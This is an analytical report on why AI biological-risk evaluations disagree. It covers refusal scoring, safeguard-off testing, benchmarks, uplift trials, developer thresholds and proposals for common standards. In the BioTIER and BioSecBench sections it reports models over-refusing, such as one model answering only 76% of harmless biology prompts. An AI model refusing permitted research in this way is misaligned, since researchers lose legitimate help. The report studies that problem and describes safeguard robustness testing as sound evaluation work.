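> In March, Brookside gave 50 written accounts of failed laboratory work to a version of Alder-3 without refusals or internet access. The model found the fault in 35 of them (70%, with a 95% interval of 57% to 83%). Trained technicians averaged 75% on the full set of 200 accounts, so the test does not show whether Alder-3 is better or worse than they are. No beginners took part.

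The revised statement replaces "extensive" with the number of questions, 50, so readers can judge for themselves whether the testing was extensive. It replaces "independent" with the name of an organisation whose funding anyone can look up. It drops "confirmed" because the interval includes the technicians' average, so the test could not confirm how the model compares with them. An auditor can count the 35 answers, recalculate the interval, and check in the settings that the internet was off.

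The largest change is at the end, where Alder's sentence was about beginners although Brookside had tested only the model. Brookside's view that Alder-3 would give a beginner a little help also rested on Alder's own tests and the opinions of three biologists. If Alder wants to publish that view, it should present it as a judgement, name the evidence behind it, and include the words "a little help", which Alder had changed to no meaningful help.

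Alder may well prefer its own shorter, more flattering version. Brookside can't write Alder's release document, but before starting work it can ask for a contract term requiring Alder either to quote an agreed summary in full or not to cite the test.

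## Why biological-risk evaluations of the same model can disagree

If a second evaluator tests Alder-3 for biological risk, its score may be very different from Brookside's 70%. The simplest cause is that the evaluators used different settings. They may also run different kinds of test, which measure different things. Two developers with the same results may also make different decisions, because their policies set different thresholds.

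### Sixty questions, two scores

Evaluator A and Evaluator B give Alder-3 the same 60 biology questions. A leaves the safeguards on and uses the ordinary reasoning setting. The model gets 27 right and 21 wrong and refuses 12, so A reports 45%. B turns the safeguards off, allows more reasoning effort and reports 41 right, or 68%. If Alder's policy requires stronger protections at 60%, only B's result would trigger them.

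A could drop the refused questions and report 27 out of 48, which is 56%. This assumes that Alder-3 would have done as well on the refused questions as on the rest, getting about seven of the 12 right. But a filter tends to block the most hazardous questions, which may require rarer knowledge and so be harder, though it may also block easy questions that mention a notorious disease. A's score should stay at 45% if the model would have failed all 12, and rise to 65%, or 39 questions, if it would have got them all right. Even 39 is two short of B's 41, so refusals can't explain the whole gap.

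The evaluators can learn more by comparing their results question by question. The comparison might look like this:

| Questions | Right for A | Right for B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 12 that Alder-3 refused for A | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| The 48 that it answered for A | 27 | 33 | 6 |
| All 60 | 27 | 41 | 14 |

Eight of the 14 extra correct answers come from questions that A's version refused. Extra reasoning may explain the other six, but so could safeguards, different prompts or marking rules, or chance. Safeguards can weaken an answer without causing a refusal, for example if the model gives a vague reply and A's grader marks it wrong. As for chance, B's run may have corrected nine of A's wrong answers among the 48 but missed three that A's run got right. If the settings made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still happen about 15% of the time.

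Either evaluator could help separate the causes by doing a third run with the safeguards off and A's reasoning setting. If Alder-3 then got 36 right, the safeguards would account for about nine of the 14 questions and the reasoning effort for about five.

Both original scores can be correct because they measure different things. A's 45% estimates what a customer would get by asking directly, and B's 68% is closer to what the model could do if its safeguards failed. Developers need both kinds of figure. OpenAI runs its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting it offers, to reflect most use, and its capability tests at the highest, according to its *GPT-5.6 August update*.

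Researchers also differ in how they count refusals. Like A, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) scored refusals as zero on a set of virology tasks. This is reasonable when evaluating a product but could understate what the model knows.

Even "safeguards off" can refer either to filters or to the refusals a model learned in training. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI disabled the filters that block hazardous requests before they reach the model. This doesn't remove any learned refusals. B should say which of the two it switched off.

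### Benchmarks of knowledge and troubleshooting

A and B at least used the same questions, but evaluators of biological risk often don't. The Frontier Model Forum divides the main methods into benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies. It also sorts evaluations by subject, from general scientific knowledge to hazardous knowledge about one stage of making a weapon. Two evaluators could both report on "biology" while testing different stages.

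A knowledge benchmark measures whether a model can recall or recognise facts, usually with multiple-choice questions. A high score is weaker evidence about risk than a low one, because someone can know a lot about biology and still lack laboratory skills.

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, examined eight developers' biological evaluations for the research group Epoch AI. They defined benchmarks as closed questions that software can mark. On 13 June 2025 they reported that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. They knew of no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had done any biological evaluations.

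These percentages are a poor measure of how much testing each company did. Ho and Berg counted ten biological evaluations for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, so the percentages would correspond to roughly four benchmarks at Anthropic and two at OpenAI. The two companies' results were also hard to compare, since outsiders seldom learn how one company's model does on another's private test.

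Models had already scored close to full marks on most public benchmarks. The main exception was SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, in which models troubleshoot virology work. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Ho and Berg considered this test much more informative than knowledge quizzes because it draws on tacit knowledge, practical know-how that people rarely write down.

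In one popular set of troubleshooting tests, the model must find artificial errors introduced into published laboratory instructions. Ho and Berg point out that an attacker could simply look up the correct version. Troubleshooting tests also rely on specialists to write the questions, and specialists describe the problem in the terms that matter. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not notice the important detail, so a model that answers the specialist's question well might get a much worse question from the beginner.

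The 2025 percentages are also out of date. OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2, as quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), includes open-ended computing problems, simulated laboratory work, interviews of the model by experts, and predictions about unpublished experiments. Anthropic's most important recent decision about biological risk rested mainly on expert judgement. A new count of benchmarks would miss much of the evidence developers now rely on.

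### Tasks with many steps

Unlike a set of separate questions, an agentic task can show whether a model can plan, notice a mistake and recover from it. To evaluate GPT-6.2, the company Sequitur Research simulated several weeks of laboratory work with harmless organisms. The model had to design the experiment, operate the instruments and interpret the data without further guidance.

Success on such a task is evidence that a model could direct work in a good laboratory. It is weaker evidence that the model could do so for an attacker, because the simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, and simulated equipment fails only in ways its designers anticipated. OpenAI also said that it doesn't yet have a threshold for what result would be concerning, so two evaluators could agree on how the model performed and still disagree about whether to worry.

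New tests can also be very small. In OpenAI's Bio-Probe, a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 results that seven academics had not yet published, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. But that is too few results to distinguish between models that differ slightly in forecasting ability.

Comparisons between a model and people depend on how much time and money each gets. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment published on LessWrong, examines Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1. In one computational design task, Anthropic told human participants to spend no more than two to three hours. The model got two hours of tool use and a million tokens, which would cost about $50 at the public price of a similar model. The reviewers estimate that the people had two to ten times the resources. If they are right,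 a comparable budget might have raised the model's score, and a second evaluator who provided one could reach a different conclusion.

### Expert red-teaming and expert marking

In a red-team exercise, specialists question a model freely and follow up on whatever looks promising. The exercise measures what those specialists could get from the model in the time available. Obtaining something dangerous shows that the model can produce it, but other experts might have succeeded where these specialists found nothing.

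OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try a version of GPT-6.2 without safeguards. The experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker who lacked specialist knowledge and was looking for ideas. They concluded that the model was weak at combining known concepts into new threats. Secrecy was justified, because a list of the ideas they tried could itself be harmful, but it prevents other specialists from checking the conclusion. The conclusion also may not hold for a knowledgeable attacker, who would write more detailed prompts.

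The LessWrong review found a similar weakness in Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic's exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few people, replacing one cautious expert with a bolder one could change the result. The reviewers agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably fell below Anthropic's upper threshold, but objected that the company had disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risk.

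Evaluators can reduce this problem by giving every model the same prompts and having several experts mark the answers. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) piloted this approach in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, using the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, a set of 1,010 open-ended prompts covering the whole course of a possible attack, including its non-scientific parts. They had chosen prompts that were hard to answer with an ordinary web search, and they took steps to limit refusals so that there would be more answers to mark.

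The model, which the team did not name, refused 8.1% of the prompts. Fifteen specialists rated its answers to the rest for accuracy, completeness, novelty, hazard to the public and how likely users were to accept them. On average the answers were fairly accurate, at 7.3 out of 10, but less complete, at 4.8. The average hazard rating was only 3.4.

Whether these results are worrying depends on how the evaluator combines the ratings. Ackerman and colleagues set a cautious cut-off of 6 out of 10 and a more tolerant one of 8. They also tried a broad rule, under which an answer counts as worrying if it is hazardous or if it is both accurate and complete, and a narrow rule, under which it must be all three.

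| Rule | Cautious cut-off | Tolerant cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | 47.6% of answers | 14.3% |
| Narrow | 10.0% | 1.0% |

Between 1% and 48% of the material in the same answers therefore counts as worrying, depending on how it is scored. The team averaged its measures into an overall grade of B+ at the cautious cut-off and A- at the tolerant one, and these grades don't show most of that range.

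A mismatch in the published results shows how much they depend on the rule. Under the broad rule and the cautious cut-off, the overall figure is 47.6%, but the figures for the nine categories of prompt range from 76% to 94%. An overall percentage can't be lower than that of every category in it, so the category figures may come from a looser rule under which accuracy alone was enough. These figures give the model an F in every category, compared with a C overall.

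The team also discarded any rating that differed from the median by more than a quarter of the scale. This changed the medians by less than 2%, so it had little effect on the totals. But readers need the discarded ratings to know how often specialists disagree about a dangerous answer.

The pilot describes high ratings as a sign of uplift, but nobody used the answers to do anything. The inference relies on the earlier check that ordinary searches could not easily answer the prompts. Together, the ratings and the check support the claim that a model offers information that is hard to find elsewhere, but they are weaker evidence about whether a person could use it.

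### Tests of refusals and other safeguards

A model can do better on a safeguard test while becoming more capable of harm. The simplest such test counts refusals. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that SecureBio built to detect both too few refusals and too many. Fifteen specialists wrote its 542 prompts. A model should refuse 398 of them when they come from the general public and answer the other 144, which cover harmless biology, including some close to what it should refuse.

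The researchers ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models. The least cautious model refused 5.6% of the requests it should have refused, and the most cautious, Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused 96.4%. Sonnet 4.6 also answered only 76.3% of the harmless prompts, while most models answered over 98%. It would therefore rank first in an evaluation that used only the dangerous prompts and last in one that used only the harmless prompts. Most of its mistakes on harmless prompts came near the boundary between harmless and dangerous, where specialists might disagree.

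Evaluations can also disagree because they define refusals differently. In BioTIER, three language models judge by majority vote whether each response contains the specific information the user requested. A reply with only general background counts as a refusal, but a substantive answer with a long warning does not. In the 60-question example, A might have marked a general reply as a wrong answer. If A adopted BioTIER's definition, it might report 15 refusals instead of 12 for the same Alder-3 responses.

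BioTIER doesn't check whether an answer is correct. A model that gives confident but wrong answers gets the same mark as one that gives useful instructions, so a low refusal rate shows poor safeguards but not necessarily dangerous ability. The benchmark also makes each request directly and doesn't follow up after a refusal, so a high refusal rate is weak evidence that the model would resist determined misuse.

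Safeguards can change within weeks. Marshall and colleagues tested four leading models again on 2 July 2026 with the same prompts and the same marking:

| Model | Dangerous prompts refused, first run | Refused on 2 July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |

In its first run, Grok 4.20 was well ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by July it was behind. Gemini's change came with a new layer of blocking outside the model. On the harmless prompts, all four scores moved by no more than about two percentage points. An evaluator that names the model but not the test date omits a detail that can change the result by 28 points.

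Later in the summer, Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring sensitive work such as virology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic had also released the same underlying model to a few trusted partners as Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted. Evaluators who tested Fable 5 in July, Fable 5 in September, or Mythos 5 could therefore report three different levels of protection for the same underlying model.

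A model's rank depends on which other models the evaluator includes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the model Beam a refusal score of 64.6% on BioTIER and ranks it second of 13 models. At least 15 of the 52 models that Marshall and colleagues tested had scored higher.

A good refusal score is also weak evidence that overall risk is low. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that open models, which anyone can download, are only about four months behind closed ones in ability. None of the open models refused even half of the dangerous prompts. One evaluator could therefore correctly report that Alder-3 is well protected, while another correctly reports that its protection makes little difference to an attacker who has alternatives.

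### Uplift studies, on screen and in the laboratory

Uplift studies come closest to testing whether AI lets someone do what they otherwise could not, which is what most people care about. But their results depend heavily on the tasks researchers assign.

Zhang and colleagues had 57 novices work at a computer on eight sets of biology problems, some for as long as 13 hours. Novices with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. But the models often did better alone than with a novice using them, because people ignored the best answers or failed to draw them out.

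In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested in a real laboratory whether AI models help novices with biology tasks. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The researchers set five tasks that together model the production of a virus, and gave no instructions or human help. The staff assessing the results did not know which group each sample came from.

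The main measure was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). These numbers are too small to tell which group was better. After the trial, the researchers pooled the data on individual tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to a large benefit.

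There were some signs that AI helped. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. An evaluator would therefore describe a modest benefit if they reported progress, but none if they reported only completion.

The trial was too small for the difficulty of the work. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core sequence. With the completion rate they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A new trial would need a little over 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. The number of participants needed helps explain why developers can't run such a trial for every release.

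Novices in both studies had models of much the same generation, so newer AI can't explain the gap between the estimates of 4.16 and 1.4. Part of the reason must be the work itself. A model can supply a correct written answer, but it can't handle the equipment, and a novice may not recognise that a cell culture looks unhealthy. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Zhang and colleagues also measured correct answers, while Hong and colleagues measured finished physical work, where one mistake could ruin the result despite many good decisions.

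The trial shows that a model can score very well on benchmarks and still provide only a small or uncertain benefit in the laboratory. High scores on written questions are therefore not enough evidence that a 2026 model gives beginners great practical help.

The trial's results don't show how much help a 2026 model gives. Hong and colleagues describe their estimate of 1.4 as "out-of-sample", but this refers to new people and new tasks of the same kind, with the same models. The upper limit of 2.62 doesn't apply to later systems, which may give better advice, and people may have become better at using them. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for the model to examine, and a more experienced group might do so routinely. The researchers warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

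The trial's conditions also differed from a real attack in ways that could have raised or lowered the result. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build. But they had eight weeks and no strong motive, and a determined person might keep going for much longer. The models had no safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much they could help if those protections failed, not how much they would have helped an ordinary customer.

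### Where Anthropic and OpenAI draw the line

Even a perfect uplift study would not determine what a developer should do. Anthropic and OpenAI have similar biological thresholds, a lower one for helping people of modest skill with known weapons and an upper one for much more serious help, but their wording differs in ways that could matter.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | **CB-1**: significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds to create, obtain and deploy known weapons | **High**: meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables novices to create known threats |
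| Upper threshold | **CB-2**: replacing or greatly speeding up the rare expertise needed to design and deploy a novel weapon | **Critical**: enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or carrying out the whole process without people |
| A recent decision | Claude Opus 5.5 has reached CB-1 but not CB-2 | GPT-5.6 is High |

The OpenAI definitions come from version 2 of the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and may change. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 after its model Astra came close to the highest cybersecurity threshold. Anthropic has already changed its own upper threshold, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), so comparing decisions about an older and a newer model requires checking which version applied to each.

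At the lower level, OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds differ in how much of an attack the model must help with. If a sound study found that Alder-3 helped beginners to make a known agent but not to obtain materials or deploy the result, the model would meet OpenAI's description but might not meet a literal reading of Anthropic's. OpenAI also compares the model with the tools of 2021, whereas both uplift studies compared AI with the internet of 2025. A control group with today's search engines and videos has more help than OpenAI's baseline allows, so such a study could understate uplift by OpenAI's measure.

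OpenAI's upper threshold, Critical, has a second route that Anthropic's, CB-2, lacks. A model that could run an entire laboratory process without human help might reach Critical even if it never had an original idea. Anthropic would instead ask whether the model could stand in for a rare expert. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gives the model's failure to do this as the reason for keeping it below CB-2. OpenAI's simulated laboratory work and its exercise with two pandemic scientists correspond to the two routes, so a poor result in one doesn't offset a strong result in the other.

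Neither lower threshold comes with a number. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that High could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. In the Hong trial, five of the 76 people without AI completed the core sequence, so the internet alone would meet a standard that required only that some novices could succeed. A useful threshold would have to specify how much the success rate must rise, and from what starting point.

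Published numbers can also be confusing. In its 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic treated a fivefold improvement over an internet-only score of 25% as a sign of significant additional risk. Ho and Berg pointed out that five times 25% is 125%, and that the company had not said whether scores could exceed 100%. Without that information, another evaluator could not have applied the threshold to its own results.

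Developers must also decide what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. Anthropic added stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out the danger. Ho and Berg largely agreed with this decision, although they thought existing evaluations gave no strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. Marshall and colleagues report that Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro below its critical level for such weapons but added precautions because the model had reached an earlier warning level.

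The burden of proof can matter more than the wording of a threshold. If a trial of Alder-3 produced the same result as the Hong trial, a factor of 1.4 with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, the true factor could be above 2 (serious uplift) or below 1 (no uplift). A developer that adds protections unless it can rule out serious uplift would then have to add them, but one that waits for proof of uplift would not.

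## Which parts of biological-risk evaluation could be made common

Evaluators could prevent many of these disagreements without first agreeing on how dangerous Alder-3 is. They could start by using the same terms, then report the same details, then settle which results they can fairly compare. Sharing tests and ways of measuring safeguards would be harder, and agreeing on when a developer must act would be harder still. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses "harmonization" for that last step, meaning a minimum threshold for every company and a shared procedure for measuring whether a model has reached it. Any company could still set a stricter limit.

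### The working group convened by NTI and Concordia AI

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing, started a group in August 2026 to work on the early steps. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* says the participants come from organisations that develop or run biological evaluations in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. SecureBio provides technical advice. Participants join by invitation, NTI doesn't publish their names, and nobody may attribute a remark to a person or an organisation. The International Network of government institutes has no Chinese member, according to the list in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, so the group gives Chinese and Western evaluators a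 channel that the Network doesn't.

The group has four lines of work. First, members will review published evaluations and decide which settings must be the same, which may differ if evaluators report them, and when results cannot be compared fairly. Second, they will connect tests to threat models, because a high score matters more if the ability would get an attacker past a real obstacle. Third, they will examine the quality of the tests, including whether repeated runs and different graders give similar scores and how benchmark results relate to uplift studies. Fourth, they will set out what extra evidence a developer needs before acting on a finding.

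The planned products are a research agenda, a taxonomy of biological evaluations, a reporting template and an interpretation exercise. Participants in the exercise would read the same published or invented finding and say what they would do about it. Their answers would show whether they disagree about the evidence, about the likely attacker and the conditions of release, or about how much risk to accept. The exercise may be the most useful of the four, because outsiders usually see only the final decision and can't tell which disagreement produced it. NTI promises to publish the group's findings and voluntary reporting conventions, but still describes them as future work.

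Participants in the group may discuss only information that is already lawfully public, and only in general terms. They may not share exact prompts, ways to bypass safeguards, unpublished test questions or results, or laboratory instructions. The group will not run or certify evaluations, audit or endorse a company's safety framework, or make release decisions. Brookside could use the group's template but couldn't claim the group's approval.

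These limits make it easier for Chinese and American evaluators to meet, and they reduce the danger that the meetings spread hazardous knowledge. But they also prevent the group from investigating disputes that can't be settled without private data. If an American and a Chinese evaluator got different scores for the same model and neither had published its settings, members could say only that nobody should compare the scores.

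### Common terms

The Frontier Model Forum's division of biological evaluations by method and subject could supply a common vocabulary. The Forum sorts the subjects into four domains:

| Domain | What evaluators test |
|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge | General biological facts and concepts |
| Scientific reasoning | Research tasks with several steps, such as reviewing literature or interpreting a graph |
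| Hazardous biological knowledge | Detailed help with one of six stages: ideation, design, acquisition, build, release or amplification |
| Automated processes | Whether the model can carry out steps itself, on a computer or in the physical world |

Most of these evaluations test a model after its training but before the developer adds protections. The Frontier Model Forum treats "safeguard evaluation" as a further label that can apply in some domains once the protections are in place. The Forum's separate brief, *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), sorts the protections by function. One category covers changes to a model's training that keep it from acquiring dangerous knowledge.

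These terms let an evaluator replace "Alder-3 did well on biology" with the narrower, clearer claim "Alder-3 did well on a benchmark of scientific reasoning". But the categories overlap. Brookside's questions about failed laboratory work test both reasoning and practical knowledge, and a test that counts refusals uses a benchmark's method but measures safeguards. The NTI group therefore plans to add to existing classifications by recording what object the evaluator tested and what the result can establish.

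The term "uplift" shows why this matters. The NTI group uses the word to mean a change in what people can do with AI help. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) uses it to mean changes in a model's benchmark scores under different access conditions, and states that it did not measure human ability. A reader who saw only the headlines might think both teams had studied people.

The only real obstacles to common terms are habit and the need for each term to mean the same in Chinese as in English. To test the terms, evaluators could have eight organisations independently sort the same twenty published evaluations into categories. If the organisations agree on most of them, the definitions are good enough to use. If they disagree on six or seven, those cases would show which definitions to rewrite.

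### Common report fields

In a common report, every evaluator would fill in the same fields. The STREAM checklist does this for chemical and biological benchmarks. The NTI group's template would extend to other kinds of evaluation, with fields for the objective, system tested, procedure, findings, assumptions, uncertainty, limitations and the decision the work is meant to inform.

According to UK AISI, the government institutes in the International Network agree that evaluators should describe each evaluation separately and state its objective before designing it. Participants in the Network's discussions couldn't agree on how flexible a template should be. A rigid template makes reports easy to compare, but a field such as "number of questions" doesn't apply to a red-team exercise. A short core for every report, with a supplement for each method, would probably work better than a single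 long form.

Some evaluators have adopted their own rules. SecureBio follows AEF-1, a standard it developed with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio asks developers for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, and also tests versions as close as possible to the public release. If every evaluator reported which of these versions it had received, readers could explain many differences between scores.

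The main obstacle is again the developers' trade secrets. It is easy to test whether a template is complete enough by giving a finished report to a team that took no part in the work and asking it to set up the same evaluation. Anything the team has to ask the authors is something the template should have covered.

### When two results are comparable

Two complete reports may still describe results that shouldn't be compared. NTI separates the system (the model, its instructions, settings, tools and safeguards) from the procedure (the tasks, the evaluator's access, the resources spent on elicitation, the scoring and the baseline). Evaluators don't always report even simple settings, such as whether reasoning effort was "high" or "max".

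The tools a model is given can matter just as much. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, describes a government test in which an Anthropic model with bioinformatics software matched and sometimes exceeded human experts at interpreting DNA and protein sequences. An evaluator who tested the same model without the software might well have reached a more reassuring conclusion.

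Evaluators also need to state what kind of attacker they have in mind. If Brookside assumes a lone beginner and a second evaluator assumes a team of graduates with a laboratory, one may call Alder-3's advice useful and the other may call it trivial. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that results based on different assumed attackers are incomparable in ways that readers can't always see. It proposes a standard way of describing the attacker, which would expose these differences while letting evaluators keep their own assumptions. A standard description would therefore be far easier to adopt than a common threat model.

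Even comparable scores show which model does better on the questions, but not which is more dangerous. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little guidance on how to combine evaluation results with models of risk, so evaluators with comparable scores would still need a good deal of judgement to assess risk.

Evaluators could test a set of comparison rules on published results. Two groups could take the same thirty pairs of scores and decide separately, from the reports alone, which pairs are comparable. If the rules work, the groups should agree, and the score differences should persist when evaluators rerun a few of the "comparable" pairs under matched settings.

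### Shared and cross-checked test sets

Both OpenAI and Anthropic already use SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, as Anterola and colleagues note. Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* reports that the industry body's AI Safety Fund supported the development of this test and of a set of benchmarks on bacterial threats.

Governments are also starting to use the same suppliers. The European Commission's AI Office has hired a consortium to provide threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. SecureBio will develop the biological evaluations and already had a contract for similar work with the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (SecureBio, 2026). If the two sets of tests are similar,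 European and American scores may become easier to compare even without a formal agreement.

The closest governments have come to a joint biological test was in 2024, when the American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release. The Frontier Model Forum lists this test among the public evaluations of biological risk and records that the institutes used both benchmarks and red-teaming. Joint testing lets two governments share expertise and stand behind one result. But it shows less about whether the institutes would have agreed if they had worked separately, which outsiders would need to know before relying on one institute's findings in the other's country.

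Specialised biological models need separate tests. Many of them produce biological sequences or structures instead of sentences, so Brookside couldn't give them its 200 questions. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) recommended a standard suite of tests for these models, which a government or third party would maintain and regularly update. Developers would no longer have to invent their own. The centre wanted the suite to start with abilities that could contribute to a pandemic, and to reuse scientific performance tests where possible. It acknowledged that automated tests for such varied models would be difficult to build.

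Evaluators who won't hand over their questions can still cross-check them. Brookside and a second evaluator could each write 100 questions to the same specification, keep them secret, and test the same three models:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookside's set | 45% | 60% | 72% |
| Second evaluator's set, if the skills match | 50% | 64% | 78% |
| Second evaluator's set, if they don't | 66% | 52% | 61% |

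In the middle row, the second set is slightly easier but the models rank in the same order, so readers could learn to adjust for the difference. In the bottom row, the models rank in a different order, so either the sets measure different skills or one of them has faults, and no adjustment would make them interchangeable. This illustration uses three models, but a real cross-check should include ten or more to support a firm conclusion.

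### Common measures of safeguards

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, has made the most detailed proposal on safeguards. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* contains seven recommendations:

| | GovAI's recommendation | What it would mean for Alder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report results on shared benchmarks, by category of biological risk, with the rate of false alarms on harmless prompts | Publish refusals of both dangerous and ordinary questions |
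| 2 | Report robustness in a standard form | Say how easily testers got past the safeguards and what the model could do afterwards |
| 3 | Judge adequacy for each major form of deployment | Give separate results for the public app, the API and any version for trusted users |
| 4 | Specify how requirements become stricter as uplift grows within a capability tier | Strengthen the safeguards before Alder-4 reaches the next threshold |
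| 5 | Report how new findings change the assessment | Update the published judgement after someone finds a new weakness |
| 6 | Introduce trusted access for vetted researchers as models become more capable | Let a vaccine laboratory ask questions that the public version refuses |
| 7 | Add other oversight where trusted access relaxes restrictions | Monitor that laboratory's account more closely |

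The first recommendation is to make BioTIER's pairing of dangerous and harmless prompts general practice. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tests agents in a similar way, across 16 combinations of model and harness. The agents missed many disguised threats and refused a significant share of routine research tasks. Refusal rates varied widely between providers, who evidently have no consensus on how much useful research to give up for safety.

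A single required refusal rate would therefore be a mistake. A consumer app and a platform for verified scientists should behave differently, as *BioSecBench-Refusal* argues, and its tasks are labeled by level and type of risk so that developers can set different limits. Trusted access also requires deciding who qualifies. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiers of access based on how risky a tool is, with criteria for legitimate users and ways to verify them.

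GovAI says its recommendations don't cover everything. Evaluations now focus on safeguards around the model and cover access controls and monitoring after release less. GovAI sketches questions about the full set of protections and suggests combining the answers into "safeguard levels" that would indicate whether a deployment is adequately protected against different attackers.

Combining the parts into such a level is difficult. Suppose Alder has a strict filter but checks identities poorly, so an average would give it a middling level. That may be too harsh if an attacker has to get past both, because the strict filter may make up for the poor identity check. But if Alder relaxes the filter for trusted accounts, the average is too generous, since someone who lies about their identity gets past both at once. An evaluator would have to test the whole system against a particular attacker,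 then publish the separate results beside the level.

Differences in testers' skill are another obstacle. To check whether a common measure works, several teams could attack the same safeguards with the same time and budget. If one team succeeds in an hour and the others fail after a week, the measure depends more on the teams than on Alder.

### Common thresholds for action

Google DeepMind's lower biological threshold refers to actors with low to medium resources, and its wording is fairly similar to that of Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower thresholds. But Anterola and colleagues consider agreement on vague wording a weak basis for a common threshold, and Anthropic has said it is hard to be confident whether a model passes its lower threshold.

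They would prefer to measure the harm that a model adds, which is the total expected harm with AI minus the total without it. They calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attacks attempted in a year by the chance that each succeeds and by the harm from a success. For cybercrime, analysts can base at least some of these figures on recorded incidents, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that analysts have almost nothing to check their estimates against.

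The chance of success is the most important figure for a capability threshold. An attack involves several stages, and if all of them must succeed, the overall chance is the product of the separate chances. Suppose a beginner has a 50% chance at the first of three stages and 10% at each of the others, which gives an overall chance of 0.5%. A model that made the first stage certain would double this to 1%, but further help at that stage would add nothing. Anterola and colleagues think a threshold should count only gains at the harder stages, because models already help so much with the stages that depend on written information.

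The proposed threshold would be met when a simulation combining experts' estimates for each stage shows AI multiplying the chance of success by an agreed figure, such as two, at the 90th percentile. A one-in-ten chance of an effect that large would therefore be enough. This settles in advance the burden of proof, which the developers' own thresholds mostly leave open.

Nobody can apply the threshold yet, because the expert estimates for the harder stages don't exist. No single biological test covers the whole process, is still difficult for current models and is accepted by the field. Anthropic's trials with experts come closest, with a factor of 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5, just below the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic reported no confidence intervals and outsiders can't repeat the trials, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 means little.

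The attacks in the proposal are also far larger than the minimum that American state laws count as catastrophic, so a developer could stay below the common threshold and still have duties under those laws.

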